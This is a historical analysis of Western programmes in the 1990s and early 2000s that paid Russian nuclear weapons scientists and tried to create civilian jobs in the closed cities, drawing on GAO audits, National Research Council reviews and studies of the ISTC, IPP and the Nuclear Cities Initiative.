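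In September workers went on strike at VNIIEF and at Mayak, the plutonium plant in Ozersk, and the nuclear workers' union called a one-hour national stoppage. About 100 scientists picketed Minatom in Moscow. The Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Workers Picket Over Wages, Funding* reports that wages were three to ten months late and that the state owed the ministry more than 3 trillion old roubles, 2.7 trillion of it for defence orders. Nilsen (1998) reports that the state owed workers in the nuclear defence sector over $421 million in back pay. At the exchange rate before the crash, that is almost exactly 2.7 trillion old roubles, so the dollar figure is probably the whole debt for defence orders, of which wages were only a part.

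The union threatened to stop all work if wages were not paid, and warned that hungry workers could cause a nuclear accident. But a protest leader promised that staff would keep to safety standards during the protest. After five years of late pay, the weapons workers were still addressing their demands to Moscow. A year later, Tikhonov surveyed their incomes and found that many were poor. Regular pay returned only as the Russian state recovered.

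### Who left and who stayed

Bukharin's figures for the age of researchers at the two institutes, in per cent, run up to 1994:

| Year | VNIITF, under 30 | VNIITF, 30 to 50 | VNIITF, over 50 | VNIIEF, under 30 | VNIIEF, 30 to 50 | VNIIEF, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3.6 | 67.1 | 29.3 | 10.4 | 69.5 | 20.1 |
| 1990 | 2.6 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 5.2 | 67.1 | 27.7 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 0.8 | 64.7 | 34.5 |

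The unpaid wages can't explain all of this ageing. At VNIITF the share of researchers over 50 rose by 17 points before 1990, while the state still paid on time, and by only 8 points afterwards. A large generation that had joined in the boom years was growing old. The near-disappearance of the under-30s at VNIIEF fits the crisis better. The figures are also less reliable than they look. The Russian experts estimated the average age at 45 at VNIITF and 55 at VNIIEF, which reverses the order in the table, and Bukharin thought that nobody outside Minatom, and possibly nobody inside it, had reliable data.

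Young people had reasons to leave: low pay, decaying laboratories, the profession's loss of prestige and a shortage of housing. Many took commercial jobs. Avangard, the warhead plant in Sarov, lost about 30 per cent of its workforce in a few years. Bukharin guesses that most of those who left went into local services, banking and manufacturing. There cannot have been many such jobs, since Bunn and colleagues found very little alternative work in the closed cities. Physics Today reported in 1998 that civilian scientists in open cities could at least supplement salaries of about $100 a month by translating, tutoring or driving a cab.

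Sarov and Snezhinsk still had about 75 per cent of their 1980s staff in early 1997, while two nuclear weapons institutes in Moscow reportedly lost two-thirds of theirs to better-paid jobs. Bunn and colleagues credit "only the intense pride and patriotism" of the nuclear experts with preventing a proliferation catastrophe. Patriotism may well have stopped people from selling secrets, but it did not keep the Muscovites in weapons work once other employers were hiring. The closed institutes therefore probably kept most of their staff because those people had nowhere else to go, as few could afford a flat in an open city.

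Older staff stayed because they could not live on their pensions. People of retirement age (55 for women and 60 for men) made up about a fifth of VNIIEF's workforce. Its director, Radii Ilkayev, thought that an extra $500 a year for each retiree could solve the problem. Paying this to those still working at VNIIEF would have cost about $2 million a year, which Minatom did not have. The institutes were under pressure to shrink, and they stopped hiring to avoid forcing the veterans out. An association of the weapons unions said that taking jobs and salaries from pensioners in the closed cities "would be a crime".

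Replacements had also become hard to find. The Soviet system of assigning the best graduates to the weapons institutes collapsed in the early 1990s, and the cities had to train their own recruits in colleges that got a quarter of the money they asked for. In one poll of high-school students in Snezhinsk, none saw a future inside the city. The institutes' best offer to a young man was exemption from military service. VNIIEF hired about 180 young specialists in 1998, far more than in earlier years, but they made up only about 1 per cent of its staff.

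### The loss of custodians

Western governments worried mainly about where departing scientists might go, but Bukharin argued that their departure was dangerous even if they took jobs at a local bank. Russia still had thousands of warheads to maintain or dismantle, and hundreds of tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium to guard. If the people who understood them left without training successors, dismantlement could stall and warheads could become less safe. Russia might also resume nuclear testing if it doubted that its remaining weapons worked.

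Bukharin calculated that, with no new hiring, VNIITF would have fewer than half of its staff left by 2005 and would practically cease to exist ten years later. This assumes that everyone leaves at about 60, but pensioners at VNIIEF were working past that age. Minatom's own survey found more than 90 per cent of key posts filled, but it covered civilian sites as well as weapons sites and may have obscured the worst cases. Bukharin concluded only that the losses "could eventually erode" the complex, and that staffing would probably be adequate in the near term. In the late 1990s the complex still had too many people overall, but VNIITF was already short of theorists and computing specialists.

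His argument is stronger for guarding nuclear material than for designing warheads. The US embassy explained in a November 1994 cable, which the National Security Archive published, that Soviet nuclear security had relied on the secret police and on isolating both materials and specialists, with little of the protection that American sites had. Once those controls weakened, much depended on the honesty and competence of the staff. Greenpeace counted 21 thefts of radioactive material in Russia in 1993 and 1994. A spokesman for the International Atomic Energy Agency thought they looked like the work of petty thieves, who took powder from laboratories because it was easy to steal.

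Maintaining the Soviet arsenal required good engineers and skilled assembly workers more than brilliant designers, because the Soviet Union had built its warheads conservatively, with plenty of spare explosive and nuclear material, and remade them before they aged. Avangard was losing these engineers and workers, but the foreign grants that had begun to reach the closed cities went mostly to senior scientists.

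## Paying weapons scientists for civilian research, 1992–1998

The first Western money for scientists in the closed cities came from American weapons laboratories, which signed contracts directly with their Russian counterparts from 1992. The ISTC started paying individual scientists in 1994 and soon paid far more than the laboratories did. The laboratories kept almost no record of where their money went in Russia. The ISTC checked timesheets, interviewed scientists in private and sent auditors, but critics still accused it of subsidising Russian weapons work.

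### Contracts between the laboratories

The Russians made the first offer in 1989, when Alexander Pavlovskii of VNIIEF wrote to Max Fowler of Los Alamos proposing joint experiments. Both men had spent decades building generators that use high explosive to squeeze a magnetic field, which makes the field extremely strong for an instant. Fowler took the letter home but had no way to respond, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion in *Los Alamos Science* among Americans who worked on the later programme.

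Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos spent a year or more seeking Washington's permission for joint work before fear of a brain drain led Washington to grant it. On 16 December 1991 the US Energy Secretary, James Watkins, asked the laboratory directors what could keep the Soviet scientists at home. Hecker suggested going to ask them, and Watkins agreed. The directors of VNIIEF and VNIITF visited the American laboratories in February 1992, and Hecker landed in Sarov on 23 February, nine days after James Baker's visit to Snezhinsk.

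In Snezhinsk, the two sides spent a day in a weapon designer's office drafting a list of subjects for cooperation, from warhead safety to pollution cleanup. Hecker (2017) reports hearing that National Security Council staff in Washington declared the document non-existent and threw it in a waste paper basket. Watkins approved cooperation only in fundamental science.

Pavlovskii told the Americans forcefully that his Russian colleagues were not interested in welfare. They wanted joint projects because working with Los Alamos would give them credibility with their own government. When Hecker urged them to take part in the planned ISTC, Belugin of VNIIEF and the senior weapon designer Yuri Trutnev called it nearly worthless. On sensitive subjects, they preferred to deal with their old rival, the United States, rather than a wider group of countries.

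In *Russian-American Collaborations*, Younger (1993) describes the first agreement, which he signed for Los Alamos in November 1992. Participants in the round table remembered the month as October. Los Alamos paid VNIIEF $100,000 to test a large generator in Sarov and another $100,000 for several of Pavlovskii's generators to use in New Mexico. This was cheap, since the Americans had spent almost $300,000 copying a Pavlovskii generator in the early 1980s. The laboratory used discretionary funds because the Energy Department did not want its weapons money going to Russia. Los Alamos paid only on delivery and did not ask how VNIIEF spent the money.

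The payments were slow to start, and Belugin grew impatient. In August 1993 he took Younger aside and told him that the institute was not receiving regular salaries and could not buy medical supplies for its children. If America would not help, he added, "we are going to have to do something else." Like his claim that summer about an Iraqi offer, this was probably an attempt to use the threat of proliferation to get aid. Younger reported the conversation to Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who then warned the Senate that neglect was driving the Russian scientists into the hands of the Chinese.

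The two laboratories carried out their first joint experiment in Sarov in September 1993. Soon afterwards, eight Russians went to Los Alamos to help measure how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor can withstand. CISAC's *When science brought Americans and Russians together* reports that the Russian generator for this work arrived by FedEx. In January 1994 Hecker and Belugin signed an umbrella contract worth up to $2 million that let new work start with an order as short as two pages. The laboratories eventually ran more than 25 joint campaigns of such experiments, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*.

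### Why the laboratories moved faster

Hecker described the method as tunnelling "underneath the bureaucracy". The laboratories had their own money, and pure science did not need approval from several government departments. Their scientists had also read one another's papers for decades, and some had become friends.

The best evidence that this mattered comes from the effort to improve how Russia kept track of its plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The two governments had been discussing this since 1992, but the talks were stuck because Russian officials would not admit to any weakness. In 1994 Younger telephoned Radii Ilkayev, then a senior VNIIEF scientist, who obtained Moscow's approval over a weekend. Hecker and Belugin signed the contracts that June. On the same visit Hecker asked how Belugin knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin first answered that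 the consequences would be grave, but after more questions he conceded, "It's a problem." A demonstration system was running in Sarov by January 1995.

Joseph Pilat, another participant in the Los Alamos Science discussion, said the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible as Washington for the earlier delay. The laboratories also had the easier job, because they were spending small sums on work that both sides wanted. They still needed their governments' permission, and PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation* describes their early independence as "modest".

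The pulsed-power work (experiments with these generators) was too small to support a city. Younger expected about $550,000 to go to Russia for it in 1996. At the round table, Hecker said he did not necessarily think the programme had converted weapons scientists to civilian work, and he did not consider that a realistic goal. He had always thought the danger of losing scientists to Iraq or Iran was small, because the scientists were patriots. He worried more that a few of them might soon help a foreign government from home over the internet.

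### How an ISTC project worked

At VNIIEF, one group with an ISTC grant was developing a way to detect gas pipeline leaks by shining a laser at two wavelengths and comparing how much of each the air absorbed. The group hoped to sell the technique to Gazprom, the Russian gas company. Such projects had to pass through several stages, each of which guarded against a particular abuse.

The institute first wrote a proposal. The rules that the ISTC's board adopted in March 1994, reproduced in the National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), required it to list the participants, costs and expected results. Funders could then check that they were paying weapons scientists and not the director's friends. Auditors later used the list to check that the people named in the plan had done the work.

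The Russian government then had to consent in writing. The founding treaty, *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* (National Research Council, 1996), required this consent to include a promise to let the auditors in. The consent requirement protected Russian secrets, but it also let Moscow decide which scientists the West could reach. By 2001, four biological weapons institutes under the Defence Ministry had still not sent the ISTC any proposals. American officials also had to rely on the Russian government's word that the people listed had weapons experience.

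The ISTC next sent the proposal to the governments on its board for review. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) follows the American process, which handled about 1,000 proposals a year for the centres in Moscow and Kyiv:

- Scientists judged whether the research was worth doing, and looked for teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists. (In 1996 the American threshold was 60 per cent with weapons experience.)
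- Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute that was also working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field.
- A further group looked for military uses. It turned down a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

The board approved projects by consensus, but each government chose which ones to pay for. There was never enough money for all the good proposals. Before the Moscow board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31. It favoured projects with many senior weapons scientists, and could still fund a scientifically weak proposal if it came from an institute that worried US officials.

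Each approved project had a binding agreement that set out a work plan, a schedule and conditions for payment. The institute could take no profit and could charge overheads of no more than 10 per cent of direct costs, excluding equipment and travel. The funding was tax-free. If the institute broke the terms, the funders could reclaim both the money and the equipment. These rules were meant to stop institute directors and the Russian treasury from taking project funds.

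The scientists recorded their working days on timesheets, and the institute sent in financial reports every quarter. The ISTC paid the scientists only after checking the reports, and it put the money in their own accounts, where their directors could not access it.

At least once during each project, ISTC staff spent a day at the institute. They inspected the results, compared timesheets with the financial reports and interviewed scientists confidentially, which let anyone under pressure from a director speak up. The Pentagon's contract auditors also visited a sample of projects. At VNIIEF, some of the equipment was in classified areas, and staff suspected that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for secrets. The institute could close off anything unrelated to the project and had at least 20 days' notice of a visit.

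### What a grant was worth

Between 1994 and 2001 the United States appropriated $227 million for the Moscow and Kyiv centres. By the end of March 2001 it had used $134 million of this for approved projects, while the European Union had contributed $105 million and Japan $37 million. Alessi and Lehman put the average ISTC project in 1998 at about $320,000 over 30 months. This money had to cover equipment, travel and overheads as well as scientists' pay.

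A senior weapons scientist earned $20 to $22 a day from a grant, tax free. The average Russian worker earned about $4 a day.

The rouble crash of 1998 cut a typical scientist's salary from about $100 a month to below $50. Ten days of grant work then paid $200 to $220, more than four months' salary. Fifty days paid at least $1,000, which the institute would have taken 20 months to pay even if it had paid on time. The ISTC allowed at most 220 days of grant work a year, worth $4,400 to $4,840.

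Scientists did not always gain this much. The National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996) notes that a director had no access to the grant but could move some of the recipient's ordinary salary to colleagues, to keep pay within the institute reasonably equal. Part of the grant then went, in effect, to people not named in the proposal. This may have been fairer, and it probably helped prevent conflict in a closed city where nearly everyone was owed wages. But it also meant that paying grants into personal bank accounts did not fully control who benefited.

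### The 1996 assessment

In May 1995 the Pentagon, which was then paying the American share of the ISTC, asked for an independent assessment. The National Research Council appointed a committee of ten, including Zinberg and chaired by Gerald Dinneen, a retired Honeywell executive. Members travelled to Russia in November 1995 and May 1996, where they dealt with 13 institutes that held ISTC grants.

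The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) was mostly favourable. It concluded that the centre had met its main aim of giving weapons scientists other work, and that the research was good. One grant-holder told the committee that the ISTC "is not corrupt!", which was high praise because corruption was common in Russia at the time. By March 1996 ISTC grants had given some salary support to about 12,500 scientists and engineers. VNIIEF had about 50 projects, which paid some 1,200 people for roughly half their time.

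The committee also complained that many of the Western scientists who had agreed to collaborate did little more than visit once a year. It thought the ISTC had made only limited progress in preparing weapons scientists for a market economy, since most of them wanted to sell what they had already made instead of finding out what customers needed. About 63 per cent of the experts on ISTC projects had a nuclear weapons background, but only 7 per cent came from chemical or biological weapons, a share the committee thought far too small for the threat.

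The figure of 12,500 people probably overstates how much had happened by then. GAO later counted 333 senior weapons scientists at work on US-funded projects in 1995 and 1,792 in 1996. The 12,500 also included junior staff and people on projects funded by other governments, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap. Many of them were perhaps listed on projects that had barely begun. GAO's count then rose every year to a peak of 6,824 in 1999.

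The committee had little evidence on whether the grants had prevented proliferation. It visited institutes that had grants, on trips the ISTC helped to arrange, and did not compare them with similar institutes that had none. About 100 scientists told the committee that the ISTC was useful, but they owed part of their income to it. At Obolensk, a biological weapons institute south of Moscow, half of the 1990 staff had left, and those who remained did not know or would not say where the best of their former colleagues were.

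The committee found no data showing that anyone with crucial weapons knowledge had gone to a proliferator. It gave some of the credit to the ISTC and some to Russian controls on people with secrets and the scientists' wish to work in their own country, neither of which it could measure. The National Research Council's *Conclusion* (1996) added that the centre could not stop determined espionage, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American bomb secrets to Moscow, could do serious damage.

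### The subsidy objection

A VNIIEF scientist with a typical grant worked half the year on lasers or pipelines and could spend the other half on warheads. In May 1995 American newspapers, citing a draft GAO report, suggested that the United States might be paying for Russian weapons work. The final report was milder, praising the ISTC's start but noting that most of the scientists still belonged to weapons institutes and might be doing weapons research part-time. Some members of Congress thought the aid was contributing to Russia's future military power. Voters also asked why the United States was supporting Russian scientists while American laboratories were laying off their own.

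A stronger form of the objection does not depend on what any one scientist did. If a foreign government pays half of a designer's income, Moscow can spend the money it saves on weapons. A grant might also keep open an institute that would otherwise have had to cut back or close.

ISTC officials answered that their aim had always been to make scientists less likely to sell their knowledge abroad, not to end weapons work in Russia. They thought a decent income, interesting work and colleagues in the West were enough for this. The 1996 committee preferred half-time grants because they encouraged openness and international collaboration. Alessi and Lehman called the centre a "safety valve" that let thousands of scientists stay at home with dignity.

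Some supporters wanted the weapons institutes to survive. Younger hoped that joint research would lead to stable funding for the Russian laboratories, and argued that their scientists needed support to carry out the planned cuts in the nuclear arsenal. Anyone who shared Bukharin's worry about losing custodians would have agreed. The position is reasonable, but supporters who held it were conceding much of what the critics alleged.

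By a rough calculation, the grants could have saved Moscow at most about an eighth of VNIIEF's wage bill. At the later rate of $21 a day, 1,200 of the institute's scientists working 110 days each would have earned about $2.8 million a year. Wages for its roughly 20,000 employees, at $100 a month, would have come to about $24 million. The true saving was almost certainly smaller, because the grants often went to scientists whose salaries would not have arrived anyway. It is also hard to believe that Russia would have let its main warhead design institute close for lack of $2.8 million.

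The objection is more serious for less important institutes, especially biological ones, where the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon and where foreign money was sometimes a large part of the budget. The ISTC provided between 10 and 50 per cent of the budget at some of the institutes the committee visited. American reviewers considered the risk of sustaining a weapons institute before they approved each project. The committee found no evidence that ISTC funds had supported military work, but it could not examine what the scientists did with the rest of their time.

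### What the auditors could see

GAO returned to the subject in 2001, when the Senate asked it to examine how the State Department chose and monitored projects. Its staff reviewed 35 projects at nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine and interviewed the scientists. GAO found that the two centres were following their own rules and correcting mistakes, which were mostly small. One scientist in Ukraine had charged for days spent in hospital, and paid the money back. Others had claimed more than 220 days in a year or had copied the planned number of days onto their timesheets. The technical auditors thought many of these scientists had worked longer than they claimed. The State Department suspended new funding at only one institute, in Russia, where some scientists on two projects could not show that they had done the work. The suspension lasted until the problem was solved.

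The larger problem was the time that nobody monitored. GAO's figures for the year 2000 show how few senior weapons scientists worked full time on American-funded projects:

| Days worked on US-funded projects in 2000 | Senior weapons scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101 to 150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151 to 200 | 447 | 7% |
| More than 200 | 207 | 3% |

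Auditors could examine only the records of the funded project, so they could not find out what a scientist did on other days, or whether someone else was also paying for the days charged to the grant. The agreements did not stop Russian scientists from doing nuclear weapons research when they were not working on the project. The institutes also got 20 to 35 days' notice of each visit, which American officials admitted was long enough to cover up problems.

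The State Department also did not know what share of senior weapons scientists it had reached. Estimates of their number at the Soviet collapse ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the 9,700 employed through American grants by the end of 2000 could have been from about an eighth to a third of them. All the funders together had employed about 21,000, which the Department thought was around half of the total, based on anecdotal evidence.

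In its reply to GAO, the Department said it trusted the centres' local monitors, most of whom were former Soviet weapons scientists. It said it kept in touch with past and present grant-holders in various ways, but considered it impractical to track what they did when they were not working for the centres. Three-quarters of them spent more than half of the working year not working for the centres.

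## The Nuclear Cities Initiative and the attempt to create civilian jobs, 1994–2003

ISTC grants paid weapons scientists for a fixed number of days while they stayed on their institutes' payrolls. The grants helped scientists through months without wages, but did nothing for people whose jobs were about to disappear. *Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities* (Rumyantsev and Kholodov, 2003) reports that Minatom intended to stop assembling warheads at two of its four plants and to lay off 35,000 to 40,000 workers in the closed cities by 2010. Sarov alone would lose about 10,000 jobs, 3,500 of them at Avangard, its warhead plant. These workers needed employers who would still be paying them after the foreign money stopped. The US Energy Department tried to find such employers through two programmes, IPP and the NCI.

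### The first attempt: IPP

The Energy Department began Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) in 1994 to turn research at the weapons institutes into products that companies would buy. GAO found in a 1999 audit that the programme had spent $63.5 million by June 1998, of which 63 per cent stayed in the United States, mostly at the Department's own laboratories. The institutes received $23.7 million. Nobody knew how much of this the scientists got, because the institutes deducted overheads and the money was subject to taxes and fees.

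The US General Accounting Office (GAO) found that the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) programme had given weapons scientists research work but no lasting commercial jobs. IPP officials did not always know how many scientists they were paying, and some of those scientists were still working on weapons of mass destruction. A few projects might also have provided information with military uses.

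After the audit the Department dropped projects that had no commercial potential and strengthened its selection process, which required every new project to have an industrial partner. Congress limited the laboratories to 35 per cent of the programme's funding. By 2001 IPP had spent over $13 million on about 100 projects in five of the closed cities. Its deputy director still hoped that some of them (artificial limbs, medical implants, radiation detectors) would reach the market in a few years. GAO audited the programme again in 2007.

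### The agreement of September 1998

The idea for a programme devoted to the closed cities came largely from the Russian-American Nuclear Security Advisory Council, a private group that published a proposal in September 1997. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin announced the Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) in March 1998. On 22 September 1998, five weeks after the rouble crash, US Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and Minatom's new minister, Yevgeny Adamov, signed a five-year agreement. It covered all ten cities but started with Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk.

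Russian officials said the cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years. The agreement did not commit the United States to any number. The United States agreed to share its experience of shrinking its own weapons complex, help choose projects, teach people to write business plans and look for investors. The NCI could work only in the municipal part of each city, outside the inner fence around the institute. The Energy Department hoped businesses would grow there and the restricted area would gradually shrink.

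In 1999 Department officials thought the NCI might cost $600 million over five years, and GAO warned that it would probably be a subsidy for many years. Sokova puts the actual budgets far lower, at $15 million for 1999 (taken from other aid programmes), $7.5 million for 2000 and $26.6 million for 2001. Congress made $10 million of the 2001 money conditional on a Russian agreement to close warhead facilities, but the two governments had still not completed the agreement that October. Estimates based on Minatom's figures suggested that closing Avangard and a second warhead plant, Start in Zarechny, and creating 10,000 civilian jobs would cost ten times as much.

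The choice of pilot cities looks odd given the figures that Rumyantsev and Kholodov reproduce. By 2000 the three had the lowest registered unemployment of the ten closed nuclear cities, at 0.8 per cent in Snezhinsk, 1.1 in Zheleznogorsk and 1.2 in Sarov, compared with 3.6 per cent in Lesnoy. Because the institutes were still avoiding layoffs, these rates are a poor measure of hardship, but they do mean that most of the people for whom the NCI was seeking new work were still in their existing jobs.

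### What $15.9 million paid for

In May 2001 GAO published an audit of the NCI's first two years. By December 2000 the programme had spent about $15.9 million, of which $11.2 million (70 per cent) went on costs in the United States. Nearly all of that went to the American laboratories, whose overheads came to about $4.4 million, almost as much as the $4.7 million that the NCI spent on Russia. The $4.7 million included computers and medical equipment that the Americans had bought, and air fares for Russians visiting the United States.

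The programme had funded 26 projects. According to the Energy Department, these projects employed about 370 people, many of them weapons scientists, and most of the scientists' work was part-time research for American laboratories. Russian officials told GAO that most of the scientists were still doing weapons work and drawing a Russian salary for it.

This comes to about $43,000 for each person engaged, of which roughly $12,700 was spent on Russia. At a rate of 370 people every two years, the programme would need about 160 years to reach 30,000 people and 270 years to reach 50,000. The comparison favours the NCI by counting a few days a week at a computer as a job. It is also partly unfair to the programme, because the first two years included start-up costs and a factory employs nobody until it opens.

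The Department thought a computing centre in Sarov could employ more than 500 people by 2005, and the company planning a dialysis factory there said it could eventually employ up to 1,000. If both projects had met these hopes, they would have created about 1,500 jobs. Minatom's first deputy minister told GAO that Russia needed help to create that many every year.

Russia's own programme did better but also fell well short. Rumyantsev and Kholodov report that it created 8,173 of a planned 15,000 jobs in the closed cities between 1998 and 2001. The federal budget was supposed to provide 3.8 billion roubles but provided nothing, so Minatom paid for almost everything from its own funds. Total spending was under $215 million, or at most about $26,000 a job. Some of these jobs were probably no more solid than the American ones. In a separate effort, the cities financed local businesses from special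 funds, but most of the resulting jobs were at municipal enterprises or existed only on paper.

### The projects

GAO's list shows how much money the Department had allocated to each project by the end of 2000, though it had not spent all of it:

| Project | City | NCI money allocated | State in early 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Computing Center | Sarov | $4,338,000 | Part-time research, first commercial work |
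| Dialysis equipment | Sarov | $1,530,000 | Buildings in preparation, no production |
| Small-business loans | All three | $1,500,000 | 279 loans made |
| Bar-code company | Snezhinsk | $395,000 | In business |
| Canola oil | Zheleznogorsk | $302,000 | Cancelled |
| Recycling of mercury lamps | Zheleznogorsk | $250,000 | Cancelled |
| Optical fibre | Snezhinsk | $120,000 | Cancelled |

A Western manufacturer had sold Russia 16 high-speed computers in breach of American export law, and they had ended up at VNIIEF. Minatom agreed to take them apart and move them to a new site outside the institute, the Open Computing Center, and in return the NCI helped to pay for the centre. The centre provided about 40 per cent of the work the NCI had created. Its programmers modelled oil and gas fields, the strength of materials and biological molecules, mainly for Los Alamos. A Los Alamos official admitted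 that the laboratory had not benefited directly from the research, but thought the work made the programmers more attractive to Western firms.

A bank hired the centre to write electronic banking software as a trial. An American engineering company needed people to model fluid flow in car engines. It tested four of the scientists with $40,000 of NCI money, trained them in the United States and signed a commercial contract in March 2001. The centre's director hoped it could support itself within seven years. But its part-time staff were also working on weapons at VNIIEF, and Rumyantsev and Kholodov feared that such jobs would last only as long as the outside money.

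Avangard had been making dialysis machines for several years before the NCI arrived. Fresenius Medical Care, a large dialysis company, wanted a partner to help it enter the Russian market, and the NCI paid to convert former weapons assembly buildings for it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2000) announced that backers had set up an Avangard Foundation that could sign contracts with Western customers and open its books to outsiders. In August 2000 Richardson travelled to Sarov to dedicate the site as a "technopark". A month later, GAO's auditors asked to see Avangard, and the Russians refused.

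In January 2001 a company official hoped to start production by the end of the year with about 150 full-time workers. That September the partners signed an agreement for a joint venture called FRESAR, but the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Joint Venture Established Between Russian Weapons Plant And the Largest Dialysis Provider* (2001) reported that the assembly lines were expected to be running by the end of 2003, two years later than the official had hoped.

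It is unclear whether FRESAR ever made anything. The Energy Department's April 2005 summary of the NCI's achievements mentions moved fences and renovated buildings but names no companies. There are indirect signs of trouble. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American foundation), Sarov tried several times to set up technoparks inside the closed city, but the difficulty of getting in deterred most investors. NTI then put $1 million into a technopark just outside the fence, which it hoped would create 2,000 jobs in six years.

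Eight of the NCI's projects aimed directly at starting self-supporting businesses, but only one had created any jobs by the time of the audit. In February 2000 six employees of VNIITF left the institute and founded a company in Snezhinsk to sell and service bar-code equipment for tracking business property. Unlike the programmers in Sarov, they had given up weapons work. The NCI paid for their office, equipment and salaries, and they signed distribution agreements with three American manufacturers. The NCI's allocation for the project works out at about $66,000 per founder.

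The Department cancelled the canola project in Zheleznogorsk before any crop was planted, after spending $114,000. Canola is an oilseed crop whose oil can be used in food, soap or lubricants, and the project first had to establish whether it would grow in that part of Siberia. The local weapons institute liked the idea, but the mayor preferred barley, which could feed livestock and also make beer and vodka for the city to tax. When the American official in charge tried to visit to argue for canola, the Russians refused her entry. The Department also gave up on recycling mercury lamps in the same city, after spending $2,000, because Minatom would not bring the equipment out of the restricted area.

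There are two explanations for the cancellation of the fibre project in Snezhinsk. GAO reports that the Russians would not let an American official see the equipment, although the same official had inspected it for IPP two years earlier. Rumyantsev and Kholodov describe what is almost certainly the same project from the Russian side. VNIITF had moved 357 people into a new civilian firm, Spektr, in 1999. The first NCI contracts arrived in March 2000, but in August VNIITF stopped financing the firm, which ceased work, and most of the staff returned to the institute. Both accounts may be true, but according to the second, an inspection would not have saved the project.

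Minatom particularly disliked the loans. The NCI gave the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development $1.5 million to open offices in the three cities, where the bank lent its own money. By February 2001 it had made 279 loans averaging $3,879, at interest of about 38 per cent, and none was more than 30 days overdue. Most went to small traders such as food and clothing shops. Minatom's first deputy minister approved of butcher shops and flower shops, but saw no future in them for weapons scientists. The bank replied that any business helped the city and might employ a scientist's spouse or children. In Snezhinsk about a third of the borrowers had once been engineers, physicists or computer specialists at the institute, though some had left it in the early 1990s. The lending seems to have been sound, but there is little sign that it moved anyone out of weapons work.

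### The company that came without help

Of the businesses GAO's auditors saw in the closed cities, the one they thought most successful had no connection to the NCI. In the early 1990s a Russian-speaking employee of a major American computer company realised how good the closed cities' mathematicians were, and how little they earned. The company made an arrangement with Sarov and started with fewer than ten people. Seven years later it had about 100 former weapons scientists writing software full time, for up to three times their old pay. VNIIEF owned part of the operation but no longer employed the scientists.

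These were the jobs the NCI wanted to create. The company used an existing skill, needed no new factory and could send its product out of the city without road transport. Its manager advised the NCI to look for more work of this kind instead of starting new ventures. However, the company created only 100 jobs in seven years, a slower rate than the NCI's own, even if the jobs were much better. Several other technology firms had shown interest in the closed cities, but none had committed itself. The company's example shows that a good match between skills and work was possible, but it gives no reason to expect 30,000 such jobs.

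### Why so few businesses came

A foreign visitor had to apply for a permit at least 45 days in advance and might still not get one. The Energy Department gave GAO a list of 25 requests that the Russians had refused since 1999. Those turned away included a US senator, a member of the House of Representatives and the commander of America's strategic nuclear forces, though the Russians later approved many of the requests. In November 2000 a dispute over access forced the cancellation of a meeting of the committee that ran the programme.

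A Minatom official called the problem of access to the cities greatly exaggerated. The official pointed out that hundreds of people had visited and said access would improve as more NCI money reached the cities. But businesses told GAO that the 45-day wait for access would cause them serious problems. Even the development bank had to train people outside the cities.

Companies that did get in were far from their customers and worked with scientists who had never run a business. Few managers could move to a closed city to help. Local tax breaks had once offset some of these disadvantages, but they ended around 2000 and investment flowed out again. The new jobs also did not suit the scientists who had lost theirs. New factories in Snezhinsk had trouble finding workers and had to hire from neighbouring areas, while production-line jobs were of little use to redundant physicists.

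The scientists could also take their skills elsewhere. The entire expert staff of NeurOK, a private firm of former VNIITF scientists in Snezhinsk, accepted better-paid jobs in Moscow. This was an economic success, but it worried Rumyantsev and Kholodov because the state had much less control over foreign travel by people who had left a closed city.

The Energy Department made matters worse by approving projects in a hurry. It drew up a review process in May 1999 but had no documents showing that approved projects had gone through it. The NCI's director said the Department had wanted to start quickly and engage the Russians. IPP, which had offices next door, required projects to have an industrial partner, but the NCI did not do so until January 2001. GAO thought most of the NCI's early commercial projects would have failed IPP's review.

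About half the projects were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. The Department allocated about $1 million to school exchanges, health care, links with sister cities and similar activities, which it believed would make the cities more attractive to investors. None of the business people GAO spoke to said these activities would make them more likely to invest. Minatom thought the work worthwhile but wanted it under a separate agreement.

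Italy's foreign ministry was more pessimistic about the cities. It was backing a European version of the NCI for Sarov and Snezhinsk, estimated to cost $50 million over five years. Its planners did not believe that either city could support new commercial businesses in the foreseeable future. They proposed hiring older weapons scientists to solve environmental and energy problems for European clients. Their 34 possible projects were expected to provide 20 to 50 jobs each, or at most 1,700 in total.

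### The Energy Department's answer

The Department accepted GAO's recommendations but thought the audit had measured the wrong thing. It argued that the NCI's purpose was to help Russia shrink its weapons complex by diversifying the cities' economies, and that jobs would follow. It said Minatom wanted large projects run from above, as under central planning, whereas American towns that had lost weapons plants had recovered through small businesses and local partnerships. GAO replied that the two countries' economies were not comparable and that the agreement itself described the goal as new jobs for displaced workers.

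The Department also denied that the NCI duplicated IPP, arguing that IPP worked inside the institutes and the NCI in the towns, and that scientists everywhere apply to several funders at once. It asked for more time because the NCI was less than two and a half years old. That was a fair defence of slow progress with the factories, but a weak one for the delay in writing review procedures. GAO asked why these had taken the Department over two years when it already had IPP's.

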